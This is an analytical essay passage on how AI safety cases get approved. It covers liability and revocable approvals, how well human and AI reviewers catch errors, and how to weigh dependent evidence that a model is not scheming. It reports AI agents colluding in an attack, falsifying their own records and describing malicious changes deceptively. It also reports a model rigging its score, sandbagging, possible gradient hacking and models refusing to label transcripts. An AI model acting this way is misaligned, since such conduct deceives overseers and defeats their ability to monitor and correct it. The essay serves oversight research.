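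People still make the important judgements under an automated rule, but earlier, when they choose the tests and the threshold. Those who set the rule and those who could have switched it off should therefore answer for a bad release. If the company hasn't named them in advance, each can say after an accident that the software made the decision.

It is safer to automate stopping than releasing, because a mistaken release may do harm that nobody can undo. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. If the pause was a mistake, it wastes some computing time, and a person can restart the run the next morning.

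### When the penalty comes too late

The same difference limits what liability can achieve. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can award damages for a breach like that, but it can't undo the harm if a model helps someone kill thousands of people.

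The threat of liability may still prevent harm by making companies more careful, but it is too weak when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that.

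Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. A judge considering that request would have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, based on the same unreadable evidence the approver faces.

A heavier personal penalty makes an officer more reluctant to sign, but it doesn't help them tell a sound safety case from an unsound one. If they can't tell the difference, they will refuse more of both. A named officer may also become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame while the schedule, the tests and the people who designed them stay the same. Fear of prosecution could even discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

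Defenders of the institutional view can answer that an officer who may go to prison has a strong reason to pay for better checks, such as having outsiders try to refute the safety case, and to wait for the results. This is plausible when the officer controls the budget and the launch date. But the penalty then makes approval safer only by getting more of the work checked, so it can't replace checking.

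### Approvals that someone can withdraw

An institution can also limit what each decision approves, so that a mistake would do less harm. Instead of approving the toxin model for the public, the chief executive could approve it for 200 employees for a month, with biology questions blocked and every session logged. The safety case would then need to show only that these employees were unlikely to cause serious harm under these restrictions.

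An expiry date on an approval forces someone to make the decision again. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a serious incident. The chance is about 11% over a year, but about 3% over a three-month approval. The shorter period helps only if reviewers consider what happened in those three months before renewing the approval. If the company renews it automatically every quarter, the yearly risk is still about 11%.

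Some events should end an approval early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. In the toxin case, a scientist might publish an easier route, or new software around the model might double its performance on the difficult step. Each condition needs someone to watch for it and someone who can withdraw the model, the role the Oxford and SaferAI researchers couldn't find.

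Withdrawal has limits as well. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. Approval to publish weights should therefore require much stronger evidence than approval for a month of internal use.

Recorded dissent helps only if someone has to respond to it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it has internal channels for reporting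 safety issues.

Staff also need to believe that objecting is safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the weeks after Altman's promise. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they warned that former colleagues now felt less free to speak. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage employees from signing a dissent report.

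The September guidelines partly address these concerns by making dissent part of somebody's job and requiring the training team to reply. Sending the report directly to the board committee as well would stop executives from burying it. It would also leave a dated record of what the approver had read before signing, which would make it much harder for an executive in Scrushy's position to say that nobody had told him.

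## Whether human and AI reviewers catch the errors that matter

Every approach to approving a safety case depends on somebody noticing what is wrong with it. A dissent report is useful only if its author spots the error. People who accept only arguments they can follow will sometimes miss a mistake in one. Passing a spot-check or surviving an attack means little if the reviewers or attackers rarely find flaws. A debate needs a judge who can recognise the false answer. An AI system's track record depends on how well somebody marked its work, and a board can penalise an executive for a bad approval only after somebody discovers that it was bad.

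The errors that matter are those that could change the approval decision. A reviewer who finds 99 misspelt names but misses one broken test has caught 99% of the errors and may still approve an unsafe model.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Research by people contains plenty of errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find. The main one is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Reviewers withhold approval when they notice an error, so training tends to remove only the errors that people notice.

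Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in a body of research, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. At the same rates, the reviewer catches only nine or ten of the remaining 55 errors, so the overall catch rate falls from 50% to 17%.

The research has improved, because slightly fewer errors now get past the reviewer. But a reviewer who still assumes the old catch rate will think that about ten errors remain, when there are about 45. It would be worse if training also taught the system to make weak work look convincing, because there would then be more subtle errors.

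AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An experienced reviewer looks first where human researchers tend to go wrong. An AI agent may go wrong somewhere else, for example by using a test file whose name reveals its purpose, and the reviewer may miss the mistake even though it would be easy to correct.

If AI agents produce ten times as much research with the same error rate, there will be ten times as many errors, and reviewers will probably have less time for each paper. One error can also spread to other research. At present, people usually choose how to measure alignment, and agents try to improve the measurement. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measurements too, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that relied on it.

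Bowkis and colleagues support these points with arguments and don't compare how often reviewers catch errors in human and AI research. They claim only that AI research could contain more errors than human research after people have reviewed both. Some features of AI research also help reviewers. An agent can leave a complete record of what it did, and a reviewer can run it on the same task 20 times to see whether it reaches the same conclusion, which few human researchers would agree to do.

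In the best-known experiment on selection for approval, from 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained small language models on human feedback. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

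A 2025 LessWrong critique argued that bugs in the training set-up could account for much of this effect. But the effect has also appeared elsewhere, in debaters that Wells and colleagues trained with a weaker judge and that learned to exploit that judge. It seems fairly safe to conclude that training on approval can make errors more convincing, but not that it usually does, and the size of the effect is unclear.

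### People who check a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants monitored the instruments less well than those without the aid, because they missed events that it did not flag. Some also followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

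An approver might accept a false claim in a safety case even though the data contradict it, or fail to think of a hazard because the case doesn't mention it. The second mistake is probably harder to avoid, since nothing in the text looks wrong.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a review which concluded that automation bias comes from how human attention works, not just from carelessness, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to cure it. It also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI system's abilities but improved it on others. An approver who can't check a safety case will often not know whether the task was within the AI system's abilities.

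Siddique's own contribution is a mathematical model, not an experiment. It describes what happens when a safety engineer reviews a list of hazards drafted by an AI system. The "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineer would have thought of alone but misses because they started from the draft. Four effects produce it, and each has a numerical value in the model.

| Effect | What the engineer does | Assumed share remaining |
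|---|---|---|
| Framing | Looks mainly for the kinds of hazard already on the list | 80% of hazards stay in view |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the AI system's findings | 30% of effort goes into looking for others |
| Self-doubt | Drops some hazards because the AI system didn't list them | 70% of new findings survive |
| Time pressure | Works to a shorter deadline because the draft came quickly | 60% of the time is left |

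Multiplying these gives about 10%. An engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone therefore finds only about 8.6% of those that the AI system missed (0.10 × 0.85). If the system finds 65% by itself, the two together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68%

which is well below the 85% that the engineer would have found without help. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI system what is missing, the model predicts 90%.

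Siddique chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The attention figure looks pessimistic, because people usually find more in the first few hours of a search than in the last few. The model also predicts 88% when people and the AI system work separately and then combine their lists, but that figure assumes three people, while the 68% assumes one. With three reviewers, the first arrangement would reach about 73%. By the model's formula, an AI system would have to find about 84% of the hazards itself before reviewing its draft was as good as working alone. (The paper gives 74%, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

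An approver can use the main idea without believing the numbers. Before opening the safety case for the toxin model, a chemist could spend an hour listing every way they can think of to make the toxin. The list would probably include the second route. A chemist who read the case first might spend the same hour checking marks for the first route, much as reviewers of AI-written code tend to accept the agent's account of what the code is for.

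### Experts who had already studied the question

Experts can catch serious faults in AI research if they know the subject well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is suited to.

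Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two papers, but not the answer. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. For each question, a researcher who had helped write the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The reviewers scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their judgements. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

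The agents had needed human help with the engineering only once, for a bug in the software that ran them. The reviewers objected to the reasoning. In one paper, the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits it studied by hand, with no clear principle. In the other, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

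These are faults in fuzzy tasks, where reviewers have the most trouble, so it is encouraging that people caught them. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, knew that an AI system had written the paper, and were also co-authors of the study. The papers were very poor, and even their length broke the conference's rules. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results, so the study provides little evidence about how well experts would catch an error in work that looks good.

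Reviewers with less time and knowledge are much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same human-written papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. An approver who is told that independent experts reviewed the evidence should therefore ask how long those experts spent on it and whether they had worked on the question before.

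The agents also had AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and never recommended accepting it in about fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, including the hand-picked examples, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints alike and added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

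An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although their other AI reviewers had been much more critical. An approver should ask to see every review, because the author of a safety case may quote the most favorable one.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the AI reviewers. To tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges that the agents ignored, the researchers would have needed some good papers as well.

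### AI systems that read transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI reviewers on METR transcripts of AI agents working on programming and research tasks. Some of the agents had behaved well, some had cheated (reward hacking), and others had hidden their abilities (sandbagging). Human reviewers at METR had labelled the transcripts in 2025, so Hall and Thompson could compare the AI reviewers' verdicts with the human labels.

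The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. They agreed on one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 rigged its score and described this in its reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

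The strongest auditors missed about one sandbagging case in five. Researchers had typically produced these cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. An auditor might see only a poor result and have to decide whether the model had failed on purpose, which is harder than recognising an explicit plan to cheat.

Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but produce more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them, along with 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Reviewers would have to read all 575 flagged transcripts to find the 80 real cases, and would still miss the 20 that weren't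 flagged.

A researcher who only wants to know how common sandbagging is doesn't need to find each case. The auditor flagged 5.75% of the transcripts, and the researcher can correct that figure for the known error rates:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

This estimate is right, but it depends on knowing the error rates precisely. If the researcher thought the false-alarm rate was 4%, the same flags would give an estimate of 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. If 20% of the transcripts contained sandbagging, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to 21%. AI auditors are therefore better at measuring common faults, such as cutting corners on tests, than rare ones that could invalidate a safety case.

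If an agent cheated so subtly that METR's reviewers labelled its transcript innocent, an auditor that also missed the cheating would be marked correct. The high catch rate for reward hacking may therefore leave out some of the cases that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to add a second auditor, ideally a model from a different company, but how much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

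Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An approver who chooses the two best models available may therefore get two that miss many of the same errors.

Shared mistakes also distort marking. If an AI judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is different.

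Some studies convert this overlap into a number of "effective votes", meaning the number of fully independent judges who would provide as much information. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on questions about how sentences relate. Their nine votes provided about as much information as two independent votes. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

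*SynthAVE* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results from using 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product descriptions for online shops. The judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

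Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of flaws. The table uses the two figures from *SynthAVE* to show how many flaws both would miss at different correlations.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.34 (different model families) | 9% |
| 0.53 (same model family) | 12% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

A second reviewer from another family is well worth adding because it would cut the missed flaws from 20% to 9%. But an approver who assumed that the two reviewers' errors were independent would expect a miss rate less than half the real one. Errors in product descriptions may also be a poor guide to errors in safety research, where reviewers' errors could be more or less correlated.

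Adding a person may help more than adding a third model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A person who catches fewer flaws than an AI system may still be useful if they catch flaws the system misses.

### Three investigators and a thousand pages

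The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to report on far more evidence than they could read. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

Redwood Research and METR's joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

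The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI provided free credits, of which they estimate they used about $400,000 worth, and they took no other payment. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, many of them directing other agents, searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found from 1 to 5 and wrote summaries. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The summaries and other analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to use much of the final results from three of the twelve main searches.

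GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and an unreleased OpenAI model accounted for nearly all the rest. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

#### What the AI analysts got wrong

The AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change in harmless-sounding terms. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive, and the investigators judged the write-up substantially misleading. When the investigators had another AI analyst review a malicious change, it suggested that the first analyst had been too harsh, partly because the other attacking agents had approved of the change.

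Some mistakes were more ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another analyst reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also overlooked some of the most important evidence. An early search for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators later came across examples and ordered a new search, which found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about.

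Until their third visit, the investigators misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the agents' messages. They took it to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They discovered this once they had a much fuller set of transcripts and could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. Anyone who approved the findings after the second visit would have misunderstood one of the main participants.

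#### The checks that worked

A small random sample exposed the biggest gap in the evidence. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the analyst could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

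The analyst took a new sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact point where an agent wrote them, and identified the likely agent for six more. The investigators concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators also had good evidence about timing. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so they estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times for comparison.

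A traced message or an estimated time can largely be checked against a right answer. The investigators had no comparable test for whether a summary had captured why an agent joined the attack. Their account of the order of events is therefore better supported than their account of the agents' reasons, even though AI systems did most of the work on both.

#### What the investigators admitted

The investigators expected their report to contain errors they hadn't caught. They thought the choice of anecdotes might make the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, since copies of it had joined other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted. Reading the transcripts might even have given it the idea of colluding. They saw no specific case of lying but weren't confident that they would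 have noticed one.

The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes. But they didn't have enough time, and they considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible. They had to choose between relying on an AI analyst they didn't fully trust and knowing much less about the incident.

This was a responsible way to publish findings that nobody had fully checked, largely because readers can see which parts to doubt. But an approver has to decide whether to release the model, so they can't leave a question open as a reader can. A warning that the analyst may have lied isn't enough for that decision, because the approver also needs to know how likely it is.

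Two further precautions might have helped. The investigators could have planted invented misbehaviour in the transcripts to measure how often the analysts reported it. They could also have given a sample to another company's model, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its internal records.

### A trial with hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which an AI agent hides errors in research papers and a team of reviewers looks for them. The exercise would replace much of this guesswork with measurement, because the organisers would record which kinds of error the reviewers missed, how serious those errors were, and which review methods worked best.

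The proposal is listed as future research, with no results. Other researchers have run experiments that resemble parts of it. In auditing games, researchers hide flaws in models, and the Elephant-Goldfish study planted defects in software design documents. Neither shows how well reviewers find a hidden error in a body of safety research, where the conclusions of several papers may depend on a mistake in another.

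A useful trial would compare several methods on the same papers. One group of reviewers could work without AI, another could start from an AI system's list of objections, and a third could write its own list first. Others could judge a debate or use auditors from several companies. Some of the papers should have no planted errors, so that reviewers can't score well by objecting to everything.

The trial would need about 90 errors for each method to distinguish reliably between one that catches 50% of errors and one that catches 70%, or somewhat fewer if every method were tested on the same ones. The errors should also change the conclusion of the research, because a trial that used mostly minor errors, such as wrong page numbers, might only show which method had the best proofreaders.

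The trial could also test the argument about selection. After each round, the organisers would tell the agent which errors the reviewers had caught and ask it to hide new ones. This would roughly imitate training an AI system on human approval. Suppose a method catches 80% of the errors in the first round. If it still catches 75% in the fifth, an approver has some reason to rely on it even as AI systems learn what reviewers look for. If it catches only 15%, an approver who relied on the first-round figure would have been far too confident.

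## Whether many partly dependent findings support one conclusion

Even if reviewers caught every error in a developer's research, the approver would still have to combine the findings into one judgement about the model. Findings that share a weakness are less reassuring together than they seem, much as ten newspaper reports of the same rumour are little better evidence than one if they all got it from the same person.

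Bowkis and colleagues call a mistake in combining findings an aggregation-level failure. Every paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but the overall safety assessment can be badly wrong if whoever combined them misjudged how their uncertainties were connected.

### Where the dependence comes from

Some of the dependence between findings comes from the AI agents that do the research, which may share weights and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model (a model that scores answers during training) also pick up its biases. Human reviewers share biases too. If every chemist on a panel learned the same route to a toxin, they may all approve a safety case that ignores another route. Findings can also be dependent because papers often share assumptions, methods and concepts. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique will both be wrong if the technique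 doesn't measure what researchers think it does.

Human research also has the last two problems. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make things worse by adding the shared weights and by producing far more research, which leaves more room for unnoticed connections.

The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built reduced ten different faults in small models, but these successes may not be as separate as they look. The team didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and if that training erased one gain, it might well erase the others.

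Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper, gave another example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. After his team trained it on some poetry, its factual answers were still inoffensive, but it readily wrote racist poems. As evidence about its poems, a thousand inoffensive factual answers would all have depended on the assumption that good behaviour carries over to poetry. Irving thinks developers' current evidence has a similar weakness, because none of it comes from superhuman models.

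### Ten findings and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next model isn't scheming and that all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. They give no numbers for this example.

Suppose the approver starts at even odds that the model is scheming. Each of the ten findings is a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, so a pass is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of doing this. The probability that the model is scheming is then

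(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well and passes every time. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten tests is now

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is scheming is

0.101 / (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9.2%

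which is more than 90 times as high. The table shows the same calculation for 2,000 imaginary models.

| | Models | Pass all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Not scheming | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scheming, and the assumption is true | 900 | about 1 |
| Scheming, and the assumption is false | 100 | 100 |

About 1,101 models pass, and 101 of them are scheming.

A perfect score is some evidence that the assumption is false. Every model passes when the assumption is false, while only about half do when it is true, so ten passes raise the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 18%. Many people would overlook this and guess 5%, which is 10% of the 50% chance the approver is left with if a false assumption makes the tests worthless.

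Running 100 tests of this kind instead of ten would lower the probability of scheming only from 9.2% to 9.1%. If the developer instead investigated the assumption and reduced the chance that it is false to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to 1.1%.

### Why checking each finding doesn't help

A reviewer could rerun all ten tests, read every transcript and correctly report that the model passed, but still miss the mistake of multiplying the results together. None of the ten papers includes that step.

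A reviewer who notices the assumption can still err by allowing for it separately in each of the ten tests. With the 10% doubt included, a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing any one test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). Multiplying the ten chances together gives a probability of scheming of about 0.25%, which is still far too low.

In a 2026 reply to the paper, a critic argued that people already trust AI-generated research less than their own, so they will discount it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main problem would be wasted effort, with overconfidence a smaller one. People probably will discount AI research, but they also need to discount it by the right amount. In the example, ten findings are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and so are a thousand. An approver who always ignores two thirds of the evidence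 would be about right with ten findings but far too confident with a thousand.

Comparing the findings two at a time may not reveal the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose finding 1 is wrong if one coin lands heads, finding 2 is wrong if a second coin lands heads, and finding 3 is wrong if the two coins match. Knowing that one finding is wrong doesn't change the probability that either of the others is wrong, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent.

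### What debate leaves open

In a standard debate, the subclaims together prove the claim. Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment isn't deductive in this way, because its parts are probabilities and the conclusion depends on how they are connected.

In the example, all ten findings are correct, so an opponent has nothing to gain by disputing any of them. The opponent can dispute the step that combines them, but only after noticing the assumption they share. The judge then has to decide how likely that assumption is to be false, and may have no log to settle the question with.

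Prover-estimator debate handles probabilities, but it deals with dependence by assuming the worst case. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as at least six of ten findings are right, and each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the conclusion fails 0.16% of the time. If the errors can be connected in any way, it could fail up to 20% of the time. The protocol's measure of stability uses the higher figure, so an approver who relies on it won't be overconfident, but the figure stays that high even when the errors are independent. Justifying a lower one requires knowing how the errors are connected.

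*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, that a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The protocol covers the same class of sufficiently stable problems as the older one. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the human judgements it uses, the protocol is optimal in a technical sense.

Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to develop protocols that can combine dependent probabilities, and to test how well AI agents predict sets of related events. Elections could provide such events. In 2016, polls in several Midwestern states underestimated Donald Trump's support, and a forecaster who treated those states as independent would have given him too low a chance of winning them all. An AI system that did well on such questions would show a relevant skill, but an election produces a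 result on a known date, and no comparable event establishes whether a model was scheming.

### Bayesian belief networks

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which statements affect which others. Each statement has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the statements that point to it. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) used these networks to calculate numerical confidence in a safety case's main claim from confidence in its evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the technique might help with dependent evidence, citing Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0.

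A network for the ten tests would have 12 statements: that the model is scheming, that it can't recognise tests, and that it passed each of the ten. Each test result would have two arrows leading to it, one from scheming and one from the assumption that the model can't recognise tests. Given the probabilities above, the software would calculate a 9.2% chance that the model is scheming. If someone left out the arrows from the assumption, the result would be 0.1%. A network therefore helps people work out what follows from the connections they know about, but not find the ones they have missed.

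It does make the known connections easy to challenge. If a colleague thinks the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the approver can change one number and see the answer rise to 17%.

A weakness of Bayesian networks is the number of probabilities they can require. A statement that depends directly on ten yes-or-no statements needs 1,024, and experts would have to guess most of them. *Safe AI* (2022), a paper on assurance for AI systems, warns that Bayesian networks and similar methods can give implausible results.

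*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that the calculated confidence in a realistic case, such as one about cyber misuse, could fall towards zero. For example, if a claim requires 60 statements to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance, the claim has only about a 5% chance of being true. But if the statements tend to be true or false together, that chance could be as high as 95%. Ignoring this dependence understates confidence in an argument that needs every part to be true, but overstates it when each part is separate evidence for the same conclusion.

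Connections between findings can also change without warning. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, perhaps to preserve its goals. If a new model learns to do this, every paper that assumed models couldn't will fail at once. Banks had a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis. They had estimated how often mortgages would default together mostly from years when house prices were rising, and the estimates failed when prices fell across the United States.

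A simpler tool would list the assumptions and datasets that each result depends on. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, the tool would flag every result that used it. One person who replied to the paper has been building an interface like this, but hasn't yet found a version they would want to use.

### Different methods and different models

The 2025 paper on confidence suggests supporting a claim with several diverse arguments. In the example, the developer could replace five of the tests with five interpretability findings. These would not depend on whether the model recognises tests, but they might all rely on the assumption that researchers have correctly identified the internal patterns involved in deception. Suppose this assumption also has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the assumption behind the tests.

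A scheming model then passes each group of five with probability 0.1 + 0.9/32, or about 12.8%, and passes both with probability 1.6%. The probability that the model is scheming falls from 9.2% to 1.6%, although the number of findings is the same. If both groups also depend on an unnoticed assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, the probability is really 3.5%.

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded that is deliberately pursuing a varied set of theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment. Resolution says all of them could fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. A proof about how a training method behaves depends on a mathematical description of training, which may be wrong, rather than on tests of today's models, so it should fail for different reasons than those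 tests would.

Very different methods can still share a basic assumption. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Irving said that alignment might be like computer security, where developers face an adversary, or more like navigation, where they search for a kind of training that reliably leads to good behaviour. Nobody knows which is right. A behavioural test, an interpretability finding and a training experiment could all be misleading if they assume alignment is like navigation when it is really like security. The host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* goes further and suggests that current safety techniques could all fail together for the same basic reasons.

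Using models from several companies reduces the dependence between findings that comes from the agents, but capable models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. It also won't help if every model uses the same flawed method.

### Fewer findings to combine

If one experiment could show whether a model was scheming, the approver wouldn't have to combine findings. Even a fairly good experiment could provide stronger evidence than the ten tests together. Suppose a harmless model is 32 times as likely to pass it as a scheming one, which makes a pass as strong as passes on five of the tests, and the experiment's main assumption has only a 1% chance of being false. After a pass, the probability of scheming would be 3.9%, less than half of what it was after the ten tests. Nobody knows how to design such an experiment, which is why developers collect so much indirect evidence.

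The approver could ask an AI agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose an alternative they call compactification. An agent would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new pieces of research, designed to capture what the whole body had taught. A separate agent would read only those pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the new pieces a higher score, which developers could use to train agents to produce better ones. People would have much less to check and fewer findings to combine.

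This is a proposal for future research. One limitation is that the score rewards the new pieces for predicting the old papers' conclusions, even if those conclusions are false. If 200 papers are wrong because they all assume that models can't recognise tests, a condensed version built on the same assumption could still predict all their conclusions.

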